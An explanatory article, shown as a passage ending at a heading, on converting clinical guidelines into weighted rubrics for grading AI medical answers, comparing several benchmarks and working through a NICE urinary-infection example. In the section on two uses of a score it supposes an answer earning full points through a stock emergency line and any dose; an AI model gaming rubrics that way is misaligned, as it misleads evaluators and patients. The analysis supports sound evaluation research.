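# Clinical guidelines as rubrics for grading AI medical answers: coverage, agreement and gaming

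## Guidelines, rubrics and graders: the basic ideas

A clinical practice guideline is a document in which an expert body reviews the evidence on a disease or procedure and recommends how to care for defined groups of patients. Guidelines are meant to help doctors make decisions, but AI researchers now also use them to grade language models' answers to medical questions. They turn the recommendations into a rubric, which is a checklist of weighted criteria. A grader, which can be a person, a language model or an ordinary program, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the points are added up to give a score. Developers publish the score as a benchmark result or use it as a reward when training the model.

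### Guidelines and their recommendations

Specialty societies and health authorities write most guidelines. They systematically synthesize the studies, grade the evidence, and then draft recommendations in a structured way, according to *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026). *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026), which criticizes medical AI's reliance on guidelines, adds that a guideline typically takes years to write, sometimes runs to hundreds of pages, and is not professionally or legally binding. Because revisions come years apart, publishers also maintain point-of-care references such as BMJ Best Practice and UpToDate, whose editors restate current guidance for each condition and update it continuously. Bergamaschi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, built their test from 436 BMJ Best Practice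 articles rather than from the guidelines themselves.

A consensus statement is a set of recommendations that experts have agreed on, usually where the evidence is weaker than a guideline requires. The distinction between the two is loose. Kaul and Khurshid define guidelines as "extensive consensus statements", and the editors of BMJ Best Practice rely on expert opinion where evidence is scarce or equivocal, so a single reference text can contain both evidence-based and opinion-based recommendations.

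The basic unit for grading is a single recommendation, which has five parts: the population it applies to, the condition under which it applies, the action, the strength with which the panel recommends the action, and the certainty of the evidence. The condition matters because patients in the same population can need different treatment. In a simplified decision tree that Bergamaschi and colleagues use as an illustration, an unstable patient with established atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) needs synchronised cardioversion (a timed electric shock), while a stable outpatient needs control of the heart rate, an oral anticoagulant and work on risk factors. A checklist that included cardioversion without its condition would give credit for recommending it to the stable outpatient.

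Guideline panels usually rate the strength of a recommendation and the certainty of its evidence with a grading system. A widely used one is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). A GRADE panel first frames its question as a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome, a structure that Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues (2025) set out in the first of seven *BMJ* articles on the core of the system. The panel then rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Core GRADE 4* that randomised trials start at high and non-randomised studies at low, and that reviewers then adjust the rating, for instance lowering it for risk of bias. Finally, the panel chooses between a strong and a conditional recommendation. Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) advise that a strong recommendation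 generally requires high or moderate certainty, and that with low certainty the recommendation should be conditional in all but special circumstances. The panel also weighs what patients value and how large a benefit they would notice, and secondarily cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity. A conditional recommendation is therefore a poor basis for a criterion such as "the answer recommends X", since a good doctor may reasonably not recommend X to a particular patient.

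### From exam questions to open answers

Until recently, researchers tested medical language models mainly on multiple-choice exams. MedQA consists of questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and MedMCQA holds more than 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. A program can mark the answers by comparing each letter with the key. But the best models have approached or passed 90% on such tests, and the company OpenEvidence announced a perfect score on the US licensing exam. Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, asks whether anyone would have treated a bad result there as evidence about the tool or about the exam. The InclusionMed Collaboration (2026), in *InclusionMed*, ran eight current models of mixed strength on three tests of medical knowledge and dropped all three tests from its index because at least three models scored 85 or more out of 100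 on each.

Harder questions could in principle raise the ceiling, but the exam would still supply the possible answers, which is a deeper fault. Someone who describes a headache to a chatbot does not list four possible diagnoses, may leave out the one fact that matters, and needs to know what to do tonight. An exam cannot show whether the model would ask for the missing fact, order needless tests or settle on its first idea. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, report that their company's clinical assistant scored 95.4% on the licensing exam but 0.68 out of 1 on the hard part of HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of open-ended health conversations. The two scales are not comparable and the company was testing its own product, so the gap is suggestive at most.

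Open-ended questions, unlike multiple-choice questions, have no answer key. Two good answers may be worded very differently, and a fluent, mostly correct answer may include a lethal dose. A physician could give each answer an overall mark, but the mark would not show what the physician had rewarded, and another physician might reward something else. A rubric breaks the judgement into statements that a grader can check one at a time.

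### Criteria, weights, penalties and graders

A criterion is one checkable statement about an answer, and a grader marks it as met or not met. The clinicians who wrote the rubrics for *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) limited each criterion to one expected or prohibited behaviour and split any that covered more. They also matched the wording to the evidence, distinguishing "should be considered" from "diagnostic of".

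A criterion's weight is the number of points it carries, and a penalty is a criterion with a negative weight. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used HealthBench to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, and they quote a criterion with a positive weight and a penalty. An answer gains 7 points if it "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" and loses 8 if it tells the user to take a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after missing one. Because a penalty describes a fault, an answer that "meets" it contains that fault. About 30% of the criteria in their sample were penalties.

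Other benchmarks score criteria differently. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, adds 6 points when an answer passes a single safety criterion and subtracts 5 when it fails, but subtracts only 1 for failing a formatting criterion. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) give every case in *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark, 30 equally weighted criteria, and concede that equal weights cannot reflect how much worse some errors are than others.

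The grader decides whether an answer meets a criterion, and can be a clinician, a language model or a program. Language models do most of the grading because there are often too many judgements to make by hand. Agnoli and colleagues, for example, had 41,180 pairs of answer and criterion to judge. Usually, the model receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and returns a yes or no. Each criterion needs a separate call, so grading one conversation may take 10 to 20 calls. The choice of grader can change the score. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a UK government re-implementation of the benchmark, uses the small model GPT-4o mini as its default grader. With that grader, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.22, compared with the 0.16 OpenAI had reported, although GPT-4o scored 0.32 in both.

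### The standard score

Suppose a rubric has criteria with weights *w*ᵢ, and let *m*ᵢ be 1 if the grader judges criterion *i* met and 0 if not. The standard rubric score of the answer is

$$s = \frac{\sum_i m_i w_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}$$

that is, the points the answer earned, penalties included, divided by the total of the positive points. Penalties enter the numerator but not the denominator. The score therefore cannot exceed 1, but it can fall below 0, and evaluators clip it to the range from 0 to 1 for reporting.

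Ravichandran and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with an example. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia has a large joint bleed and that their blood pressure is still falling after treatment with clotting factor. The company's assistant gives a page of sensible advice on management but does not mention calling for help.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
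| Instructs the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences | +10 | not met | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | met | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | met | +7 |
| Recommends factor replacement with specific dosing | +8 | not met | 0 |

The answer earns −3 out of a possible 25 points, or −0.12, which clipping raises to 0. The one omission counts twice because the answer misses out on 10 points and also loses 10.

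Clipping each answer's score at zero gives a benchmark score at least as high as clipping only the average. The pseudocode published by Ravichandran and colleagues clips each answer, while Inspect Evals clips only the average over the whole benchmark. For two answers that score 0.6 and −0.4, the first method gives 0.3 and the second gives 0.1. The difference may be large on hard questions, where many answers score below zero. Ravichandran and colleagues compare their assistant's score of 0.68 with a published 0.46 for OpenAI's GPT-5. If they followed their pseudocode and OpenAI clipped only the average, some of that lead comes from the clipping.

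### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025, and later work on medical rubrics mostly uses it for comparison. It contains 5,000 conversations between a user and a model, each ending with a message that the model under test must answer. Language models generated most of the conversations. A group of 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria. The median conversation has 11 criteria, and each criterion has a weight between −10 and +10. GPT-4.1 grades the answers.

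Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes. The largest are global health (22%), responding under uncertainty (21%) and fitting the language to the user's expertise (18%); emergency referrals make up about 10%. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes. Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria and accuracy for 33%, followed by awareness of context (16%), quality of communication (8%) and following instructions (4%). Most criteria belong to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" recur across many, and OpenAI also collected physicians' verdicts on model answers for these criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) count 60,896 such verdicts from 186 physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. These verdicts are the main evidence on how much GPT-4.1 agrees with doctors and how much doctors agree with one another.

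A good answer can get a HealthBench score that would be a failing mark on an exam. Physicians who wrote answers without AI help scored 0.13. In *ClinConsensus*, physicians' answers met only about 10 of the 30 criteria on average, as judged by other physicians. These low scores probably don't mean that the doctors gave bad advice. One reason for them is that doctors write briefly. The experts who answered the *WHBench* questions averaged 94 words, against 200 to 500 for a typical model, and a rubric with many positive criteria gives credit for each further point that an answer mentions.

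HealthBench Professional followed in 2026. Its 525 cases come from clinicians' own queries to a model, and physicians again wrote a separate rubric for each case. These rubrics are much shorter, with about two criteria per case and 1,135 in total. According to *InclusionMed*, GPT-5.4 grades the answers, scores are adjusted for answer length before averaging, and only the final mean is clipped. The InclusionMed project kept this benchmark and dropped the original HealthBench, on which its eight test models' scores had a standard deviation of at most 4 points out of 100. Even the top models can still improve on HealthBench Professional. Across the ten highest-ranked models in the project's index, the median score was 69 for patient communication and 47 for medical calculation.

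Physicians wrote the criteria for both benchmarks without using a fixed procedure to derive them from guidelines. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark built from guidelines, objects that HealthBench does not transparently explain why one criterion outweighs another or formally link its rubrics to the hierarchy of medical evidence. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, worry that relying on expert opinion could make regional habits and personal idiosyncrasies part of the standard.

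The objection is right about procedure but may overstate the difference in content. Kaul and Khurshid could trace about 86% of HealthBench Professional's criteria on clinical facts or decisions to a passage in a guideline or a similar authoritative document, so physicians seem to largely write down what the guidelines recommend anyway. But tracing physicians' criteria back to guidelines doesn't show which recommendations they left out. Someone would learn that by starting from a guideline and converting its recommendations into criteria one by one.

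### Two uses of one number

A rubric score can serve as a benchmark result or as a training reward. In benchmarking, an evaluator runs a finished model on the questions and compares its average score with those of other models. In training, an algorithm uses the scores to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely over many rounds. A faulty criterion shifts a benchmark result a little, but a model trained on it can learn the fault. *CLR-voyance* (2026) uses rubric scores to train a model for hospital decision support. Another language model writes the rubrics, which must include at least one criterion from each of HealthBench's five axes. Mutisya and colleagues propose tying such rewards to version-controlled guidelines with GRADE ratings attached, though their paper is a roadmap, not an experiment.

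Whether the score can be trusted, in either use, depends on what the criteria cover, whether graders agree on when an answer meets them, and whether a model can game them by raising its score without giving better advice. The haemophilia rubric raises all three questions. None of its four criteria separately checks whether the dose of clotting factor is right for this patient. Two careful graders could disagree on whether "get senior support" counts as calling for help. An answer could well get all 25 points by opening with a stock line about the emergency team, naming fluids and giving some dose, correct or not.

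## How a recommendation becomes a scoring criterion

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the health service in England, has a guideline short enough to convert into criteria by hand. It covers lower urinary tract infection, a bladder infection that typically causes burning and frequent urination.

Suppose a family doctor asks a model how to treat a 45-year-old woman who has had these symptoms for two days and has no fever. The doctor doesn't mention pregnancy or earlier infections. The question comes in two versions, one with no kidney result and one with an eGFR of 38, and the same rubric has to cover both. The eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate) measures how well the kidneys filter the blood, in millilitres per minute, and a lower number means poorer function.

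### A rubric for a urinary infection

For women who are not pregnant, NICE advises prescribers to consider either an immediate antibiotic or a back-up prescription, which the woman uses only if her symptoms worsen or don't start to improve within 48 hours. The first-choice drugs are modified-release nitrofurantoin, 100 mg twice a day for 3 days, if the eGFR is 45 or more, and trimethoprim, 200 mg twice a day for 3 days, if the risk of resistance is low. If the first choice fails or doesn't suit the patient, the prescriber can prescribe pivmecillinam, fosfomycin, or nitrofurantoin if the woman has not already had it. Prescribers should also explain when to seek medical help, and advise on pain relief and on drinking enough to avoid dehydration.

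Five criteria and a penalty cover most of this. The weights are invented for the example.

| Criterion | Weight | Basis in the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a listed antibiotic with its dose and duration | +8 | "Consider" an immediate or back-up prescription; table of drugs |
| Checks for pregnancy and kidney function | +6 | Separate drug tables for pregnant and non-pregnant women; eGFR limit for nitrofurantoin |
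| Explains when to seek further help | +4 | Advice to give with every prescription |
| Recommends pain relief | +2 | "Advise" on paracetamol, or ibuprofen if suitable |
| Recommends drinking enough fluids | +2 | "Advise" on fluids |
| Recommends a drug unsuitable in this patient's poor kidney function (nitrofurantoin at an eGFR below 45) | −8 | eGFR limit for nitrofurantoin |

An answer earns all 22 positive points if it recommends trimethoprim at the right dose, asks about pregnancy, takes account of the kidney result and gives the other advice. An answer that recommends nitrofurantoin to the woman with an eGFR of 38, skips the checks and gives the other advice earns 8 + 4 + 2 + 2 − 8 = 8 points, for a score of 8/22, or 0.36.

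### What the conversion loses

The strength of the recommendation disappears almost at once. NICE uses "offer" where there is clear and strong evidence of benefit and "consider" where the benefit is less certain, a distinction repeated in *UTI (lower)* (2019), its visual summary of this guideline. In an earlier manual, NICE explains that it chose to express the strength of its recommendations through wording instead of GRADE's labels. A rubric writer who rewords the sentence therefore removes the only mark of its strength. In the table above, "consider" has become a requirement worth 8 of the 22 points. The same criterion would be faithful for a pregnant woman, for whom the guideline's wording is "offer an immediate antibiotic prescription".

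Two answers to the version without a kidney result show the effect. One recommends nitrofurantoin immediately at the right dose, with advice on pain relief, fluids and when to return, but doesn't check anything first. It earns 16 points, or 0.73. The other asks about pregnancy and kidney function, explains that a woman with mild symptoms may prefer a back-up prescription, gives the same further advice and leaves the choice of drug to the doctor. It earns 14 points, or 0.64. The lower-scoring answer is arguably closer to the guideline, because NICE tells prescribers to weigh the severity of symptoms and the woman's preference, among other factors. The Scottish guideline body goes further and recommends considering anti-inflammatory painkillers as first-line treatment for women under 65 with mild symptoms, according to BMJ Best Practice's *management approach*. An answer that followed this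 advice would also miss the 8 points.

Alternatives and exceptions can also be lost. The antibiotic criterion keeps its alternatives only because it refers to a list, so the grader needs the list too. A writer who wants each criterion to stand alone might name only nitrofurantoin, and an answer that recommends trimethoprim would then earn no points for it. The penalty omits the exception that lets doctors use nitrofurantoin with caution at an eGFR of 30 to 44 when they suspect or have proved multidrug-resistant bacteria and the potential benefit outweighs the risk. An answer that correctly applied this exception to the woman with an eGFR of 38 would lose 8 points. The writer can restore all these conditions, but that makes the criterion long and requires the grader to judge several things at once.

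The guideline does not supply the weights, and they do not follow the strength of its wording. Pain relief and fluids, which carry the firmer "advise", are worth 2 points each, while the "consider" recommendation is worth 8. This is defensible because a weight expresses how much a point matters to the patient, whereas the strength of a recommendation expresses how confident the panel is that most patients should follow it. But it leaves the weights to the rubric writer's judgement alone. NICE also does not explicitly tell the prescriber to ask about pregnancy. The need to ask follows from the separate advice for pregnant women, who should have a urine sample, an immediate antibiotic and a seven-day course instead of a three-day one.

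Guideline writers also don't intend every recommendation as a standard for judging people. NICE expects professionals to take this guideline fully into account alongside the patient's needs and preferences, but states that applying it is not mandatory. *The key to wording used in this guideline*, from the UK's National Osteoporosis Guideline Group (NOGG), allows adherence to a strong recommendation to be used as a performance or quality indicator, and marks conditional recommendations with "consider". By that standard, the advice on pain relief and fluids would make reasonable criteria. The antibiotic criterion would need rewording, perhaps to "presents an immediate or back-up antibiotic as an option and relates the choice to severity and preference".

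### Choosing the source text

Developers who want thousands of criteria need a procedure for making these choices. Four published procedures differ greatly, beginning with the documents they accept.

In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected 6,115 documents for a benchmark called CPGBench from health departments, medical societies and guideline platforms across nine countries and regions, plus two international organisations. They used GPT-4o to identify true clinical practice guidelines by features such as graded evidence, clear recommendations and references. This step was mainly meant to remove consensus statements and position papers, which they consider less rigorous than guidelines. It left 4,792 documents, and removing those published before 2015 left 3,418.

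Med Evidence Bench, the benchmark described in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, accepts consensus statements as sources and labels them separately from guidelines. Its corpus of roughly 40,000 documents has three tiers. Tier A contains current national and international evidence-based guidelines and regulators' safety documents, tier B contains peer-reviewed consensus statements, and tier C contains textbooks and hospitals' validated operating procedures. Rubric writers give priority to tier A but can also use the other two.

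Keeping consensus statements and labelling them seems better than discarding them. CPGBench's filter is an imperfect test of rigour. No human checked how well GPT-4o had sorted the documents, and those it kept include a technology appraisal of a single cancer drug, which is used to decide whether the health service should fund a treatment. The same advice can also appear in both consensus statements and guidelines. Tan and colleagues mention a 2025 British recommendation on pregnancy after weight-loss surgery and suggest that a 2019 consensus paper may already have contained similar guidance. If so, their procedure would discard the advice when it appeared in 2019 and accept it in 2025.

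A benchmark without consensus statements will also tend to leave out rare diseases. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that guidelines mostly deal with common conditions, because rare diseases often lack the evidence to support a guideline. Med Evidence Bench has 432 criteria related to rare diseases, but it is unclear how many of them rest on consensus statements.

The other two procedures don't treat consensus statements as a separate class. *GAPS* starts from one lung cancer guideline, published by the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres. Its software searches for evidence in guidelines first, then systematic reviews, randomised trials and finally observational studies, and this list doesn't name consensus statements. Bergamaschi and colleagues extract their records from BMJ Best Practice, whose editors combine guideline advice with expert opinion, and the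 records have no field to separate the two.

### From text to criteria

The lung cancer benchmark is the most elaborate of the four. Thoracic surgeons at Peking University People's Hospital and engineers at Ant Group built it for *GAPS*. They started with the guideline and collected the papers it cites, the papers those cite, and one further layer of citations. They then froze the collection, giving each document a permanent identifier and recording the citation path that led to it. Software builds a graph and a topic tree from the guideline itself. The graph has only two kinds of node, conditions and interventions, joined by relations such as "indication", "contraindication" and "line of therapy". The tree follows the guideline's headings and cross-references, so each passage keeps its place in the document.

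Templates applied to the graph and tree produce questions about facts and explanations. For questions about decisions, Gemini 2.5 Pro generates fictional patient cases and checks whether the frozen evidence supports the decision fully, partly or not at all. Unsupported cases are excluded. Of the 92 published questions, 68 test facts or explanations and only 24 concern a decision about a patient.

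An agent, which here means a language model that plans its own searches, then writes the rubrics in five steps:

1. It restates the problem as one or more evidence questions in the form that GRADE panels use.
2. It searches the frozen documents in the order of evidence described above.
3. If it finds too little, it relaxes the question in a controlled way, for example by broadening the population, while keeping qualifiers that matter for safety.
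4. It summarises what it found and notes how certain the evidence is.
5. It extracts criteria from the summary, sorts them into tiers, merges duplicates and records the citations.

Positive criteria fall into three tiers. Must-haves cover the decisive recommendation or threshold, should-haves cover qualifiers and adjustments, and nice-to-haves cover extras such as monitoring or counselling. The four harm tiers are irrelevant text (S1), errors that don't change the advice (S2), inferior choices (S3) and dangerous recommendations (S4). Any S4 error sets the whole score to zero. In the urinary example, the antibiotic would probably be a must-have, the condition about kidney function a should-have and fluids a nice-to-have. Recommending nitrofurantoin at a low eGFR would probably be an S4 error.

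The 92 questions have 1,691 criteria in total, about 12 positive and 7 negative per question. The sorting is not entirely convincing, since at least one question has no must-have criterion. The S1 tier has no written criteria of its own. Instead, a matching procedure compares the answer with the positive criteria and applies a small penalty to text that matches none of them. Sound advice could therefore be penalized as irrelevant if the agent didn't include it in the positive criteria.

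CPGBench has much simpler criteria. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o copy each recommendation word for word and record its strength and level of evidence, the patients or situation it applies to, the action and the goal. This gave 32,155 recommendations, a little over nine per document. For each recommendation, DeepSeek-R1 then wrote one conversation between a patient and a doctor and marked where the doctor applies it. The researchers gave the model under test only the conversation before that point, and the model had to write the doctor's next reply. GPT-4o returned 1 if the reply contained the recommendation and 0 if it did not. In effect, each conversation has a rubric with a single criterion, so no one has to choose weights.

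The drawback is that a reply must contain one particular recommendation at one particular moment. In the urinary example, a good doctor might ask about pregnancy in the next turn and prescribe in the turn after that. That first reply would score 0 if the target recommendation was the antibiotic. Tan and colleagues asked clinicians whether the recommendation was reasonable to expect in the next reply. Clinicians in every region rated over 92% of the sampled conversations as fully reasonable, but other next steps may also have been reasonable.

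The Google pipeline, published in November 2026, keeps more of the guidance's branching structure. Bergamaschi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash parse the treatment section of each BMJ Best Practice article into a decision tree. Each node describes a group of patients and lists treatments marked as first-line, second-line or adjunct. The researchers instructed the model to group equivalent alternatives as options, list treatments that belong together as separate entries in the same plan, and put a treatment for use after another has failed on a later branch. NICE's table of antibiotics would fit this structure well, with trimethoprim and nitrofurantoin as options and pivmecillinam on a later branch for patients who don't improve. The model also extracts alternative diagnoses, investigations and complications as plain lists.

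For each path through a tree, and for each item on the lists, Gemini writes two to four candidate cases, including atypical and borderline ones, together with a reference plan. After checks, the pipeline had 32,621 cases, from which Bergamaschi and colleagues drew 3,200 for their main benchmark, 800 each for treatment, diagnosis, investigations and complications. The grader compares the whole answer with the reference plan on a four-point scale, from adherent to a major deviation, rather than using a weighted rubric. An answer can also get the top grade if it gives a clinically appropriate alternative to the plan, such as an equivalent drug of the same class. The pipeline can also write a checklist for a case, but the main benchmark doesn't use it for scoring.

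Physicians write the criteria in Med Evidence Bench. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* describes how 14 clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals produced 1,536 items with 6,411 criteria. Seven wrote criteria, three verified the evidence, two settled disputes and two set the scope and rules. The items are 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines, 852 short scenarios that supply exactly the facts needed, and 365 full laboratory reports in which the model has to spot the problem itself.

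The physicians' rules allow only one behaviour per criterion, so the urinary rubric's check for pregnancy and kidney function would become two criteria. The rules also prevent any medical claim from scoring twice within an item, so the writer would have to separate the credit for checking kidney function from the penalty for ignoring it, or merge them. Weights reflect clinical importance and potential harm, regardless of how long an answer would need to be. The physicians still choose the numbers by judgement, as in the invented example.

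### What is checked against the source

The four procedures now look like this side by side.

| | Who writes the criteria | Check against the source | Evidence strength | Guideline update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GAPS* | An AI agent | Agent works only from frozen documents and records citations | Agent notes certainty in its summary; tiers show importance | Needs a new frozen collection |
| Tan and colleagues | GPT-4o copies recommendations | People check a sample | Stored in a field; ignored in the verdict | New documents go through the pipeline |
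| Bergamaschi and colleagues | Gemini writes a reference plan | Rules and models check every record | Priority of treatment only | Model compares editions |
| *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* | Physicians | Physicians and an AI agent check every criterion | Separate fields, and careful wording | Versioned links identify affected criteria |

The most obvious error to look for is an invented criterion, and Bergamaschi and colleagues check for it most strictly. Simple rules first check the structure of each tree, such as whether it has no loops and every end point has a treatment. A model then compares the extracted record with the original article and treats any drug, dose or test missing from the article as an error, even if it is medically correct. A separate audit looks for hazards, omissions and inaccuracies, and the pipeline repairs the flagged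 records. Another round compares each finished case with both the record and the article, and the pipeline makes up to five attempts to replace a case that fails.

The process is thorough, but Gemini models do the extraction, case writing, checking and grading. If they misread a passage the same way each time, the checks could miss the error. No specialist audited every case, and a review of a selection found occasional parsing errors in the trees.

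Tan and colleagues had clinicians and medical students compare a small sample of the extracted recommendations (1,160, from 106 documents) with the originals. The reviewers found 97% at least partly correct. Some of the errors were subtle. For example, GPT-4o extracted a sentence about rehabilitation that read like a recommendation but was actually part of the committee's comments. The check didn't measure how many recommendations GPT-4o missed. It must have missed some, because the pipeline cuts off any text beyond GPT-4o's limit of 128,000 tokens (word fragments), so a long guideline can lose its final chapters.

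A criterion can also be wrong for the patient even when it matches its source. For example, NICE recommends three days of nitrofurantoin, but not for pregnant women. Med Evidence Bench checks for this most explicitly. An AI agent compares each criterion with the linked passage and returns one of three verdicts: verified, insufficient evidence or applicability mismatch. It considers the patient's age, condition and medicines, the type of test, its units and thresholds, and the country and version of the document. Physicians review each finding, resubmit the criterion until it passes, and make the final decision. In the Google pipeline, a model similarly checks that the invented patient meets every condition on the path through the tree.

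The main safeguard in *GAPS* is that the agent can't search outside the frozen collection. Clinicians preferred its automated questions to human-written ones more than half the time, which is reassuring about the questions but doesn't test the criteria. The developers regard human validation as essential for accuracy and safety. Outsiders can at least inspect the criteria, since the 92 questions are public. Bergamaschi and colleagues cannot release their cases because the publisher licenses the text. Tan and colleagues provide a list of websites and promise to release the code to rebuild their data.

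### Whether the strength of the evidence survives

Med Evidence Bench preserves the most information about each recommendation. Its evidence records store the document's tier, the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation as separate fields, with none inferred from another. They need to be separate because a tier A guideline can contain a conditional recommendation based on very weak evidence. Physicians word the criteria to match the evidence, so a recommendation to "consider" an action should become a criterion about considering it.

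CPGBench keeps the original verb in the copied text, but the scoring doesn't use it. One recommendation, from a British guideline on gambling, is for professionals to consider a brief motivational interview with people who are reluctant to seek help. A reply that leaves out the interview counts as a failure to adhere, as if the guideline had required it. Tan and colleagues found the most extraction errors in the separate field for strength. That field may also be empty for many British recommendations, which make up about a fifth of the set, because GPT-4o enters "(none)" when it finds no explicit grade and NICE conveys strength only through its wording.

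In Google's decision trees, the label "first-line" doesn't indicate how strong a recommendation is. Nitrofurantoin is a first-choice drug for a urinary infection even though the recommendation to prescribe at all is only "consider". The tiers in *GAPS* don't indicate strength either. A must-have criterion is central to the answer, but the evidence for it could still be weak, especially for the seven questions that the developers deliberately set in areas where evidence is incomplete or conflicting.

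None of the four procedures uses the certainty of the evidence to calculate the score. Even in Med Evidence Bench, a criterion from a weak consensus statement can carry as much weight as one from a strong guideline recommendation if the physicians consider it equally important. Developers could change this fairly easily if the rubric records the strength of each recommendation, for instance by reporting a separate score for strong ones. Doing so would be much harder if the strength was never recorded.

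### When the guideline changes

If NICE lengthened the course of nitrofurantoin from three days to five, the antibiotic criterion would reward outdated advice until someone corrected it. A frozen collection such as the one behind *GAPS* makes results reproducible, but criteria generated from it would keep the three-day course until the developers froze a new collection and regenerated them. *GAPS* leaves updating to future work.

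In CPGBench, the new edition would be added as a separate document with its own recommendations and conversations. The old edition might also remain, because Tan and colleagues excluded documents that a website marked as archived but downloaded everything from websites that gave no status. The benchmark could then contain one conversation that requires three days and another that requires five, and a model could meet both requirements only by giving different advice to similar patients.

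Bergamaschi and colleagues can automatically find what changed after the editors of BMJ Best Practice revise an article. A model compares the old and new versions, ignores changes of style and extracts the differences in clinical advice. Of the 283 US articles that changed between December 2025 and September 2026, 140 contained a substantive clinical update, so about half the revisions would have needed no change to the criteria. So far, though, the researchers have used the comparison to write a separate set of test cases, and the main benchmark still uses the articles as they stood in July 2026.

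Med Evidence Bench has, in principle, the most precise way to update criteria when a guideline changes. Each medical claim links to a particular version and passage, so its developers can list the criteria that depend on a changed passage and send only those back to the physicians. They have not yet tried this across successive editions of a guideline. In the urinary rubric, a new course length would be easy to trace to the antibiotic criterion. A change affecting the pregnancy check would be harder to trace, because the check follows from how NICE divides its advice between groups of patients and is not stated in any single sentence.

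## What makes a rubric executable

A rubric is executable if its rules yield a verdict on any answer without further expert judgment. Experts may have used a great deal of judgment to write the rubric, but nobody has to consult them about each answer. The verdict doesn't have to be correct. A program that searches for the word "nitrofurantoin" is fully executable, even though its verdict can be wrong.

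A grader usually needs both medical knowledge and careful reading to apply a criterion. For example, it may have to know which drugs are unsuitable for patients with weak kidneys and work out whether the answer recommends one of them. A rubric is more executable the more of this work its writer does in advance.

### One criterion in four forms

An answer loses 8 points under the urinary infection rubric if it recommends a drug that is unsuitable given the patient's poor kidney function. A writer could word this penalty in at least four ways for the woman with an eGFR of 38.

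1. A plain-language criterion: "Recommends a drug unsuitable for this patient's kidney function." A language model reads the answer and decides. It has to supply the limit itself, and a model that remembered 30 instead of 45 would let nitrofurantoin pass.
2. A yes/no item with explicit thresholds: "The patient's eGFR is below 45 and the answer recommends nitrofurantoin for her. Exception: the eGFR is 30 to 44 and the answer reserves the drug for suspected or proven multidrug-resistant bacteria, where the benefit outweighs the risk." The model still does the reading but no longer needs to know the limit.
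3. A decision tree: "Is the eGFR below 45? Does the answer recommend nitrofurantoin for a woman with this eGFR? Does the exception apply?" The penalty follows only from yes, yes and no. The model answers one question at a time, and a log shows where it went wrong.
4. A program, such as this short one in Python:

```python
import re

def unsuitable_drug(question, answer):
    egfr = re.search(r"egfr\D{0,15}(\d+)", question.lower())
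    if egfr is None or int(egfr.group(1)) >= 45:
        return False
    for sentence in re.split(r"[.;!?]", answer.lower()):
        if "nitrofurantoin" in sentence:
            if not re.search(r"\b(not|never|avoid)\b", sentence):
                return True   # subtract 8 points
    return False
```

The program finds the kidney result in the question and stops if the result is missing or is 45 or higher. Otherwise, it looks for a sentence in the answer that mentions nitrofurantoin without the word "not", "never" or "avoid".

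Three short answers test the four forms. The paraphrase is "Prescribe Macrobid twice a day for three days" (Macrobid is a brand of nitrofurantoin). The negation is "Do not give her nitrofurantoin." The conditional recommendation is "Nitrofurantoin is the first choice provided her eGFR is at least 45; otherwise give trimethoprim." The program's verdicts below follow from its code, while the verdicts for the other forms are what one would expect from a competent language model.

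| | Paraphrase | Negation | Conditional recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | Penalty | No penalty | No penalty |
| Plain-language criterion | Penalty, if the model knows the brand and the limit | No penalty | Probably no penalty |
| Yes/no item | Penalty, if the model knows the brand | No penalty | Probably no penalty |
| Decision tree | Penalty, if the model knows the brand | No penalty | No penalty, since the question specifies her eGFR |
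| Program | No penalty (wrong) | No penalty | Penalty (wrong) |

The writer can fix the paraphrase by adding brand names, but the conditional recommendation is harder to fix. If the program skipped sentences containing "if" or "provided", it would also fail to penalize "If she has no allergies, give nitrofurantoin", which deserves the penalty. Its success on negation is unreliable, because "Nitrofurantoin is not a problem at this level" also escapes the penalty. The program omits the exception for resistant bacteria because it is hard to list the words an answer might use to say that the benefit outweighs the risk.

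### Programs that read patient records

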